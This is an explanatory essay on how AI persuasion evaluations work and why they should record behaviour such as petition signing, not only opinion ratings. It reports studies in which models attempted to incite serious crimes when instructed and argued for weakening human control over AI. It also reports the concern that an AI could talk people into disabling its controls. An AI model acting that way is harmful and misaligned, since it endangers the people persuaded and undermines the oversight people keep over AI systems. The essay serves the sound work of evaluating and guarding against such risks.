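# Why AI persuasion evaluations should measure more than belief change

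## What AI persuasion evaluations measure now

AI persuasion evaluations test how far an AI model can change what people think or do, or how readily it tries to. AI developers, government institutes and university researchers run them, mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the most common version, a person states an opinion, talks with a model instructed to change it, and then states the opinion again. The evaluators compare the result with the answers of people who had no such conversation, and treat the difference as a measure of the model's persuasive power.

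Persuasion tests are one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. Developers usually run these evaluations before they release a model, while they can still add safeguards or hold it back. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its published rules for severe risks, sets out how the company uses the scores to make decisions. For each type of risk, Google defines a critical capability level, the minimum capability at which severe harm becomes a real possibility, and sets an alert threshold somewhat below it. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches no critical level, Google considers its risk acceptable. A low persuasion score therefore helps justify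 releasing a model, and that justification leaves out any harm the test cannot detect.

Evaluators are concerned about several harms, including mass political influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, worry that persuasive models could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the best ones, or help people stir up unrest in a rival country. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists economic, physical and psychological harm to individuals, as well as the erosion of democracy. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, warn of a danger specific to AI, that a system might persuade people to disable its controls and so gain more freedom to act without oversight.

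In all of these cases, the harm comes from something people do, such as voting, paying, joining a movement or switching off a safeguard. A change of belief can lead to these actions, but people can also act without one. They can forward a story they doubt, sign a petition for a cause they already backed, or repeat a party's line to show whose side they are on. Tests built on opinion ratings may miss this kind of harm, depending on what they record.

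### The before-and-after experiment

A participant, usually someone paid to take part in online studies, first reads a statement and rates how true it is, or how far they agree with it, on a scale from 0 to 100. This rating is their stated belief. If the statement concerns a policy, party or politician, psychologists would call the rating an attitude (a favourable or unfavourable view) and keep "belief" for matters of fact. Evaluators mostly use the same scale for both.

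A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. People in the treatment group chat by text with a model that argues for one side. People in the control group have no persuasive conversation, though in some studies they read something instead. Everyone then rates the same statement again. Each person's belief change is the difference between their two ratings.

Belief change alone would be a poor guide to the model's influence, because people's answers wander between two ratings for reasons of their own. They think harder the second time, or read the statement differently. Random assignment deals with this. Since chance decides who talks to the model, the two groups should wander about equally, and what remains after subtracting one group's average from the other's is the treatment effect:

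treatment effect = (average second rating, treatment group) − (average second rating, control group)

Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre". Half then talk with a model that argues in favour, and their average rating rises from 40 to 52. The other half hear no argument, and their average rises from 41 to 43. The treatment effect is the difference between the final averages, 52 − 43 = 9 points.

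That figure is slightly too low, because the model's group happened to start one point behind. Researchers correct for such accidents by fitting an equation to everyone's ratings at once:

second rating = a + (effect × treated) + (b × first rating) + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people who talked with the model and 0 for the rest, and b measures how closely second ratings follow first ones. If b is 0.9, the correction adds 0.9 × 1 point, and the estimate becomes 9.9. Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for first ratings this way, mainly to make the estimate more precise.

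An average effect of about ten points might mean that every participant moved by ten points, or that a fifth of them moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. The second pattern is much more alarming for someone worried about recruitment to an extremist group, but the average is the same in both cases. Random assignment also doesn't rule out the possibility that some participants change their answers to please the researchers. Someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing one side of a question knows which way their second answer is supposed to move.

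The scale also limits how much change a study can record, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues in the first part of their study partly because each had moderate public support, which left room for attitudes to move in both directions. That is sound practice for measuring attitudes, but people who already agree with the model contribute little to the result, even if the conversation changed how ready they are to act.

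### The "Levers" study and the voter experiments

The *Levers* study is the fullest example of the design. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, carried it out with several universities and published it in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement on a three-item scale and explained their view in writing, then had a conversation of two to ten turns. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns, which took about nine minutes.

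Across the conditions tested, the conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. To find out how much the conversation contributed, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead. The conversations moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than the message did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52%) more with its GPT-4.5. So the message moved people by about seven points and the conversations by about ten.

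The researchers followed up with participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. It is hard to attribute a shift of around four points that lasts a month to politeness towards the researchers.

Most of the study examines what makes a model persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which surprised people who expected the danger to come from tailored messages. Model size mattered more, with each tenfold increase in training compute associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The larger gains came from post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from large amounts of text. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several candidate replies would move a participant most, and had the chatbot send that reply.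 This raised a small open model that could run on a laptop from about six points to about nine, matching a version of GPT-4o.

The strongest evidence of how the models persuade people came from varying their instructions. Each model was randomly given one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and first drawing out the listener's own views. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing 10.6 points of persuasion, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. They estimate that the density of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in effect between conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by commercial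 developers.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, and telling a model to use facts changes more about a conversation than the number of claims it contains. The correlation across strategies is 0.76, with an uncertainty interval from 0.05 to 0.99. It seems safe to say that the density of claims matters, but how much it matters is less certain. One version of GPT-4o was also less accurate when told to use facts, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under the other instructions. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

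All of these numbers come from ratings of policy statements. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's summary of the study, gives as one reason for the work that AI might influence "what people think and do". But the study measured persuasion as a difference in average opinion, and it did not require participants to sign, pay for, share or attend anything.

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues took the same approach to elections, running experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which chatbots argued about candidates. According to the summary in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The agreement with the *Levers* findings is reassuring, although Hause Lin worked on both studies. Preference for a candidate is closer to an action than agreement with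 a policy is, but people still report it in a survey.

Other researchers have since extended the design. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* to compare arguments for and against conspiracy theories, and Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues also list gaps in earlier experiments with human participants, including that they measured changes in belief but not behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the large academic studies, but less so of developers, some of whom had already studied behaviour.

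### What developers and regulators test for

Among the large developers, Google has the most explicit rules on persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and the April 2026 version keeps it. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it. For models that reach the level, Google recommends only moderate protection against theft, arguing that harm from manipulation builds up slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

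Because of the word "and" in that definition, a model that changed people's minds without affecting their conduct would seem to fall short of the level. A model that got people to act without changing their beliefs would also seem to fall short on a literal reading, though Google may not intend to exclude it.

Google's November 2025 test of Gemini 3 Pro measured both belief change and willingness to act. Of 610 participants in the UK, some talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The rest read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google recorded participants' opinions on a numerical scale before and after, then whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Flashcards can also persuade, so this is a stricter comparison than one with a control group that sees no arguments. It estimates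 how much more persuasive a chatbot is than ordinary written arguments.

Google reported the results as odds ratios. In a hypothetical example, if 30 of 100 people change their minds after a chat and 20 of 100 do so after the flashcards, the odds are 30 to 70 (0.43) and 20 to 80 (0.25), so the odds ratio is about 1.7. On most measures, the model beat the flashcards by a statistically significant margin. Google found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the new model was not near the alert threshold.

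The comparison between the two models deserves less confidence than it received. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, noticed that for one measure, how often people crossed from one side of an issue to the other, the average odds more than doubled from the older model to the newer. The error bars were so wide that even this increase was not statistically significant. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive and Google had too few participants to show it. A test meant to give early warning should be large enough to find the change it is meant to detect. Measuring behaviour makes this harder, because donating and signing are yes-or-no outcomes that carry less information per participant than a 100-point scale.

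Google also distinguishes efficacy, which is how far a model succeeds in changing people, from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques. Other evaluators often fail to separate the two. Gemini 3 Pro used such techniques more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. Google relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model has reached the critical level, because that level concerns what a malicious user could achieve. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described its research on manipulation as the foundation for these product tests. In the autumn of 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still treated harmful manipulation as a separate risk, with its own threat models and testing by outside groups.

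Other evaluators measure only changes in opinion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 technical report on several kinds of AI risk, counts persuasion as successful if it significantly shifts the opinion of a person or another model. By that criterion, it gives success rates for six models, from 82.2% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 to 98.8% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also gives the average size of the shift, which ranks some models differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max succeeded more often than Doubao (95.5% against 82.2%) but moved opinion less on average (3.25 against 3.64). Which of the two is the more dangerous persuader therefore depends on the measure chosen, and neither measure covers behaviour.

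OpenAI has moved away from such testing. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Google's rules, used to track persuasion as a category of severe risk. The company removed the category in April 2025 and said it would instead handle persuasion through rules for how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These steps address what customers do with a model without measuring how persuasive it is, and the framework no longer sets a threshold for persuasiveness.

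Before that, OpenAI had relied partly on a test built from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Kowal and colleagues group it with a 2024 study from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because in both, people assessed arguments that a model had written without knowing anything about its readers. Anthropic's participants rated a claim, read an argument for it and rated the claim again. Neither test is still in use. In *Levers*, a model that could reply to people persuaded them about 50% more than a model that delivered a single text, which suggests that both tests understated the risk even when they were new.

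Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where these systems cause significant harm or are likely to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks they should assess. It describes the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions. Because the Code's definition uses "or" where Google's uses "and", it covers a model that changes people's behaviour without changing their beliefs. A developer that measured only opinions would not be assessing the behavioural part of the Code's definition.

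No experiment can test directly for the harm that the law addresses. Akbulut and colleagues explain that researchers may not seriously injure participants to see whether a model could. Every persuasion test therefore measures a milder outcome, such as an opinion rating or a small donation, as a proxy for that harm. Choosing between these proxies requires judging which is closer to the harm.

### Tests that leave stated belief out

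Some evaluators chose early on to measure behaviour instead of belief. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a set of dangerous-capability tests that they had tried on the first generation of Gemini models. Several of the persuasion tasks measured what participants did, for instance whether a chatbot could get them to click on a link or give up some of the money they had earned in the study. For the link task, the researchers needed to know only whether the participant clicked, not what they believed about the link. The models are long obsolete, but the tasks show that measuring behaviour was practical in a laboratory two years before the current debate, at a cost that a developer was willing to bear.

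OpenAI built similar tests that use only language models. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other to say a particular word. Success is again measured by an action, which is easy to count. The weakness is that a model stands in for the person being persuaded. Kowal and colleagues note that such tests assume a language model reacts to pressure much as a person would, and that many researchers dispute this.

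Kowal and colleagues' own test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, avoids the difficulty by scoring only whether the model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. They define an attempt as any content with the apparent aim of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Including reinforcement makes this definition broader than anything a before-and-after rating can detect, because a message that strengthens an existing view may not change the rating.

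In the test, one model is told to persuade a user of a given statement. A second model plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100, so the user always disagrees at first. They talk for three rounds. A third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a further check detects refusals. The 600 statements fall into six groups: harmless facts, matters of taste, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, human control of AI, and incitement to grave crimes. The software can track the simulated user's belief from round to round, but Kowal and colleagues did not use that feature in any experiment they reported.

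The test's accuracy depends on the AI judge. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of messages, and the judge's labels matched their majority label 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the most serious topics. The judge was poor at grading how hard a model was trying to persuade, so the test records only whether the model tried.

The main finding of 2025 was a gap in the safeguards against persuading people to commit crimes. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with a hundred serious crimes, but when instructed to persuade someone else to commit the same crimes, it tried in 59% of cases. Developers had evidently trained their models to recognise requests for help with crimes but had thought less about requests to incite them.

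By early 2026, some developers had closed this gap. Kowal and colleagues repeated the test and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on the gravest topics less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion about 90% of the time when it did little reasoning before answering and about 25% of the time when it did a lot, while the other two models stayed near zero at either setting. A single attempt rate can therefore mislead unless the evaluator also reports the reasoning setting.

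One group of statements is directly relevant to the fear that an AI system might recruit people to its own cause. For these, the persuader is told to argue for weakening human control over AI, and in 2025 most models did so. Kowal and colleagues caution that their models were obeying an explicit order, whereas safety researchers worry about a system that starts persuading on its own, perhaps after building a user's trust over months. Willingness to comply is a weakness in a model's training, and they regard testing for it as a first check that later tests will have to go beyond.

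The test can cover topics as harmful as murder because it uses no human participants. No ethics committee would let researchers try to talk volunteers into murder, so researchers can't directly measure success on the topics where it would matter most. An attempt rate measures how often a determined user could get the argument written. Researchers need experiments on milder topics to study how many readers would come to believe it, and how many would act on it whether or not they believed it.

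## The argument for measuring more, premise by premise

The case for adding measures of behaviour to persuasion evaluations has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most persuasion evaluations record stated belief.
2. Much of the harm that evaluators want to predict comes from what people do: they pass content on, take action, or close ranks with a group.
3. Change in stated belief does not reliably track change in those outcomes.
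4. Evaluators can measure those outcomes at acceptable cost.

Therefore evaluations should measure them as well as stated belief.

The conclusion is that evaluations should keep the rating scale and add other measures. Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Measuring one thing to learn about another often makes sense, provided the first is a good indicator of the second. Medical researchers have studied for decades when one measure can stand in for another, and their account of how such substitutes fail applies to persuasion with little change.

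### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to prevent strokes and deaths. A trial that waited for enough strokes and deaths would need many patients and several years, so researchers often measure blood pressure after a few months instead. Blood pressure is then a surrogate outcome, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome they care about. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of trials rely mainly on a surrogate, depending on the disease and the definition used. Researchers choose surrogates because they make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, and sometimes for ethical reasons. Persuasion researchers have the same reasons for using an opinion rating, which takes a few seconds to collect and harms nobody.

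In a trial in the late 1980s, two heart drugs improved a surrogate measure, the number of extra heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Researchers took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. The medical digest Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

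Extra heartbeats do predict death, so a correlation between surrogate and outcome is not enough. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter criterion: once we know the surrogate, the treatment should tell us nothing more about the true outcome. The review *Informed decision‐making* gives it in symbols, which simplify to:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t. S is the history of the surrogate up to time t, Z is the treatment the patient received, and the vertical bar means "given". If the two sides are equal, the surrogate captures the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a treatment that affects the surrogate must also affect the outcome.

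In a persuasion experiment, S is a person's final opinion rating, Z is whether they talked with the model, and the true outcome might be whether they sign a petition. If the rating is a perfect surrogate, then among people who end at 70 out of 100, those who talked with the model should be exactly as likely to sign as those who did not. If 32% of those who talked with the model sign and only 20% of the others do, the conversation affected signing in a way the rating didn't measure. The model may have made the cause feel urgent, or simply asked people to act.

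Such a comparison can mislead, though, because participants are randomly assigned to talk with the model but not to end at 70. Some people in the model's group may have started at 55 and been persuaded to move to 70, while those in the control group were at 70 all along, and these two groups may differ in how readily they sign things. A more practical check is to test many models and prompts on both outcomes and see whether those with larger effects on opinion also have larger effects on behaviour. This is looser than Prentice's criterion but closer to what a developer needs to know when deciding which model requires more safeguards.

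### Size, ranking and people

Two hypothetical models are each instructed to win support for a petition. Compared with a control group, model A raises average support by 10 points on a 100-point scale and the share of people who sign by 3 percentage points. Model B raises average support by 4 points and the share who sign by 12 percentage points.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks more dangerous |
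|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support | 10 points | 4 points | A |
| Rise in share signing | 3 percentage points | 12 percentage points | B |
| Extra signatures per 100,000 conversations | 3,000 | 12,000 | B |

An opinion rating can get the size of the effect wrong here. Suppose an evaluator tests model A on both outcomes and finds a conversion rate of 0.3 percentage points of signing for each point of support. Applied to model B, that rate predicts an increase of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 percentage points, or 1,200 extra signatures per 100,000 conversations. The true figure is ten times as large. Evaluators could measure this error once and correct for it if it were the same for every model, but they can't when the conversion rate varies between models.

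The rating also ranks the models wrongly. If a developer set its alert threshold at 8 points of support, model A would receive extra scrutiny and model B would go on sale. The same problem affects the choice of prompts. Evaluators usually look for the prompts that make a model most persuasive and test it with those. If they choose prompts by their effect on opinion, they may never try the ones that are best at getting people to act.

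Finally, ratings alone can mislead evaluators about whom a model affects most. Suppose half of model B's users supported the petition beforehand and half did not. Support could rise by 8 points among the non-supporters and not at all among the supporters, for an average of 4. Signing could rise by 4 percentage points among the non-supporters and 20 among the supporters, for an average of 12. Of the 12,000 extra signatures, 10,000 would then come from people whose opinions had not changed. An evaluator with only the ratings would conclude that the model mainly affects non-supporters, and might design safeguards for them.

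### Corrections that changed beliefs but not preferences

Some of the best evidence from outside AI that belief and choice can diverge comes from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested whether correcting Donald Trump's claims changed what voters believed, and whether it changed their opinion of him.

They ran the first experiment on 30 September 2016 with two online samples, one of 1,203 people and the other of 2,983. Each participant read one of five articles, chosen at random. The control article was about birdwatching. Another summarised Trump's convention speech, in which he suggested that crime was rising steeply. A third added a fact-check citing official statistics that showed a long decline in violent crime. The remaining two also included a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort. In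 one he rejected the statistics, and in the other he also said that the FBI could not be trusted. Participants then said how crime had changed, on a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a larger increase, and rated Trump from 1 to 5.

In the smaller sample, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 on the crime question after reading the speech without a correction. The average was 3.31 with the fact-check, and 3.62 and 3.65 when Manafort's replies were added, so most of the correction's effect remained even when their own side attacked it. The fact-check hardly changed supporters' opinion of Trump. Compared with the uncorrected article, it lowered his rating by an estimated 0.10 points in one sample and 0.21 in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Supporters became more accurate about crime but rated the article as less fair and less accurate.

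The second experiment addressed the possibility that the first came too late, after voters had heard the correction and made up their minds. Participants agreed to watch the first televised debate and, as soon as it ended, read Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. On a five-point scale, the correction reduced the mistaken belief by 0.34 points among Hillary Clinton's supporters and by 0.54 among Trump's. Five days later, the researchers found no effect on how people rated Trump or meant to vote. Trump's supporters had become slightly less likely to think he had won the debate.

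The 0.21-point drop in the first experiment was not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from a fall of nearly half a point to a very slight rise. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse in support but not a modest loss. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that they corrected one claim at a time, made by a candidate already notorious for exaggeration. A series of corrections, or a less familiar politician, might have produced a different result.

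The experiments also did not measure behaviour. An intended vote is a survey answer, and an AI evaluator would put the crime question and the rating of Trump on the same kind of scale and call both belief. The experiments do show that changing a belief relevant to a choice need not change the choice. Voters have many reasons for backing a candidate, and most can give up one without reconsidering the rest. Someone who judged the fact-check by its effect on beliefs about crime would have greatly overestimated its effect on the election. In a safety test, that error would be a false alarm. It would be more dangerous to miss a model that changes what people do without changing their ratings, but the fact-checking experiments provide no evidence that this happens.

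### Premise 1: what evaluators record

Published research still mostly fits the first premise. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI persuaders with human ones. They extracted 12 effects and classed ten as attitudes, one as an intention and one as behaviour. Where a study offered a choice, they preferred intentions and compliance to ratings of how effective a message seemed, so they hadn't simply overlooked behaviour. The one behavioural effect measured how often people taking a quiz gave the answer the persuader had argued for, which is close to a stated belief.

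Their search ended in May 2025, and the premise has become less true since. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes existing work as overwhelmingly about attitudes, but its own experiments counted signatures on real petitions. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and followed every conversation with two behavioural tasks. Depending on the topic, participants could sign a petition, stake a bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen, or give up part of their pay for a trial of a food supplement.

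Even these tasks don't fully separate behaviour from belief. Akbulut and colleagues showed each participant a petition that matched the side of their final rating, so only people who ended up on the model's side of the scale could sign the model's petition. The task can detect a supporter who becomes more willing to act, but not someone who signs without agreeing.

Counting the tests that developers and government institutes now use before a release would settle whether premise 1 is true. It would be false if most of those tests recorded behaviour and the results counted in the release decision. The conclusion would then describe what evaluators already do, so the argument would no longer be urgent, though it wouldn't be wrong.

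### Premise 2: whether false belief is a harm in itself

The obvious objection to the second premise is that a false belief can leave a person worse off even if they never act on it. If a chatbot convinces someone that their family despises them, that person has already been harmed. Akbulut and colleagues go further by distinguishing process harm from outcome harm. On their account, manipulation always does process harm because it bypasses a person's ability to reason, whether or not their beliefs or behaviour change. A test of propensity can measure process harm, unlike a petition or a rating scale.

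A false belief about vaccines may also have no consequences until the person who holds it has a child. A behavioural task at the end of a ten-minute conversation would miss this danger, while a belief rating would record it. This is a good reason to keep measuring belief, but premise 2 still holds because it is about much of the harm, not all of it.

Sharing is a more awkward case, because when someone forwards a false story they don't believe, most of the harm probably still depends on other people believing it. However, evaluators question only the person who talked with the model, so they can observe whether that person shares the story but not whether readers believe it.

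Refuting premise 2 would require showing that people's conduct contributed little to real cases of the harms evaluators fear. This is hard to imagine for fraud, because the loss is a payment someone makes. It is easier to imagine for the erosion of democracy, where widespread false belief might itself be much of the damage.

### Premise 3: how unreliable the relation has to be

The third premise has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, a model's effect on belief is unrelated to its effect on behaviour. In the weak form, the two are related, but with enough exceptions that an evaluator who relied on belief alone would sometimes make the wrong decision. The conclusion needs only the weak form. The strong form is implausible as a general rule, since a person who has come to oppose a cause is presumably less likely to give it money.

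There is serious evidence against even the weak form. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) asks whether people who design persuasive messages can pick the better one without measuring behaviour, which is often impractical. O'Keefe compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If that held for conversations with AI, opinion ratings would usually put models in the right order, and the example of models A and B would be an exception.

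In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the AI conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. O'Keefe's evidence, which points the other way, is far broader, but it concerns how messages rank across a large literature. A measure that ranks messages well overall can still rank two particular models wrongly or fail to show who is acting. Safety testing exists to catch unusual models, so a good average record is less reassuring here than it would be to an advertiser.

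Akbulut and colleagues' results also suggest that changes in belief and behaviour go together in some cases and not in others. In the public policy experiments, people who talked with the model differed from those who read flashcards in their beliefs and in signing petitions, but not significantly in donating. In the finance experiments, beliefs changed and people staked more of their bonuses, but they were not significantly more likely to ask for professional advice. In the health experiments, beliefs differed between the groups but neither behavioural measure did. Some of this variation may be noise, and the health flashcards were unusually persuasive.

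Another of their findings is a difference between countries that may not be due to the AI. Participants in India made more commitments on health and public policy than those in the UK and US, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. But people in one country may sign and donate more readily whatever a chatbot tells them. Showing that the AI caused the difference would require comparing its treatment effects in each country.

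The weak form would be false if evaluators measured both belief change and behaviour across many models and prompts, and found that belief change predicted behaviour well enough to put every model on the correct side of an alert threshold. The prediction would also have to hold among people who already agreed with the model, and for more than one kind of action, because a rating that predicts petition signing may not predict donations.

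### Premise 4: what the extra measures cost

The fourth premise is partly established, since some developers already run behavioural tests. The difficulty is recruiting enough participants in the limited time before a release.

Manyara and colleagues advise medical researchers who rely on a surrogate to consider recording the true outcome too, even if the trial is too small to give a conclusive result for it. These data help show whether the surrogate is reliable and can reveal harms it misses. An AI evaluator could likewise follow an existing opinion test by giving participants the chance to sign a petition or donate money. One test might provide little evidence about behaviour, but results from a dozen models would begin to show how well opinion ratings predict it.

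A deeper problem is that the new measures are also surrogates. A signature or a small donation stands in for something like joining a riot or handing over life savings. These small actions seem closer to the harm than a rating does, because people give up something real. But suppressing extra heartbeats also seemed close to preventing deaths, and some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. Premise 4 would fail if a useful test needed more participants than any developer could recruit before a release, or if the actions that evaluators can feasibly measure predicted serious ones no better than an opinion rating does.

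## Judging a claim accurate and choosing to share it

Misinformation researchers have often asked people both whether they think a news story is true and whether they would share it. This work predates most of today's AI models, but it is directly relevant to premise 3. If people are willing to share stories they would call false, a test that records only their beliefs will miss some of what they spread.

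The best-known experiments are the seven studies in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*.

### Two questions about the same headlines

In August 2019, about 1,000 Americans looked at 36 headlines that had circulated on social media, each with its picture and opening sentence. Half were true, and half were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. Half favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it online. All participants used Facebook or Twitter and had said they would consider sharing political content, so the results describe people willing to share such content, not the public as a whole.

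Whether a headline was true affected people's accuracy judgments much more than their willingness to share it. They judged true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but were willing to share them only 5.9 points more often. Political fit affected sharing more than truth did. A headline that favoured the participant's own party gained 10.1 points in accuracy judgments and 19.3 points in willingness to share.

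The supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* gives a regression from which one can work out the percentage of "yes" answers for each kind of headline:

| Headline | Judged accurate | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| True, favours own party | 79% | 47% |
| False, favours own party | 18% | 37% |
| True, favours other party | 64% | 24% |
| False, favours other party | 13% | 22% |

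People were more willing to share a false headline that suited their party than a true one that didn't (37% vs. 24%), although they were much less likely to call it accurate (18% vs. 64%). For example, 51.1% of Republicans said they would consider sharing a false headline about the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" wearing suicide vests, but only 15.7% thought it was accurate.

Different people answered the two questions, so the experiment did not show any individual choosing to share a story they disbelieved, but its results still imply a minimum for how often this happens. Because the groups were randomly assigned, the sharing group would have rated about 18% of the false, own-party headlines accurate if asked about accuracy instead. Even if people were willing to share every one of those, the other 19 points of the 37%, just over half, must have come from headlines they would have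 called false.

The wording of the questions may have widened the gap a little. It is easy to say yes to "Would you consider sharing". The other group had to judge whether the headlines described events "in an accurate and unbiased way", so some people may have answered no to a story they thought was true but slanted. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why three times as many Republicans would consider sharing one headline as believed it.

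Pennycook and colleagues considered three explanations for why people share false news. People might mistake false stories for true ones (confusion), care about other things more than truth (preference), or care about truth but not think about it when they decide what to share (inattention). Confusion can't be the whole explanation, given the figures above. The researchers noted, as evidence against preference, that participants most often said it was "extremely important" to share only accurate news. In a separate survey of 401 Americans, people rated accuracy as more important than whether a post was funny, surprising, interesting or in line with their politics. These answers are weak evidence, because few people would tell a researcher that they don't mind spreading falsehoods. A better test requires a situation where preference and inattention would lead to different results.

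### The limited-attention model

The researchers derived such a prediction from a mathematical model of the decision to share. The benefit a person expects from sharing story x is:

U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

F(x) is how false the story seems to that person, from 0 to 1. Each C is another quality of the story, such as how funny it is or how well it suits the person's politics. Each β is how much the person cares about that quality, and each a is 1 if the person is thinking about it and 0 if not. In the simplest version, the person shares the story if U is above zero. Economists' standard models of choice set every a to 1, which means people always weigh everything they care about. Pennycook and colleagues assume instead that people can attend to only a few qualities at once and that the situation largely determines which.

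Suppose a voter comes across a very funny story about a politician she dislikes. She would call it false if anyone asked, so F = 1. It suits her politics perfectly and makes her laugh, so those two qualities also score 1. She cares about accuracy most, with a weight of 1, then politics (0.8) and humour (0.3). If she can think about two qualities at a time, there are three possibilities:

| She is thinking about | U | Decision |
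|---|---|---|
| Politics and humour | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | Shares |
| Accuracy and politics | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 | Doesn't share |
| Accuracy and humour | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 | Doesn't share |

If accuracy crosses her mind 40% of the time, she shares stories like this one the other 60% of the time. A reminder that makes her think of accuracy 50% of the time would reduce her sharing to 50%. It would not change her values or her belief about the story, so her rating of how true the story is would stay the same.

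A different voter might give politics a weight of 1.5 and humour a weight of 1.2. For him, U is positive in all three cases, so he shares the story with or without a reminder to think about its accuracy. If reminders reduce the sharing of false stories, then at least some people must resemble the first voter.

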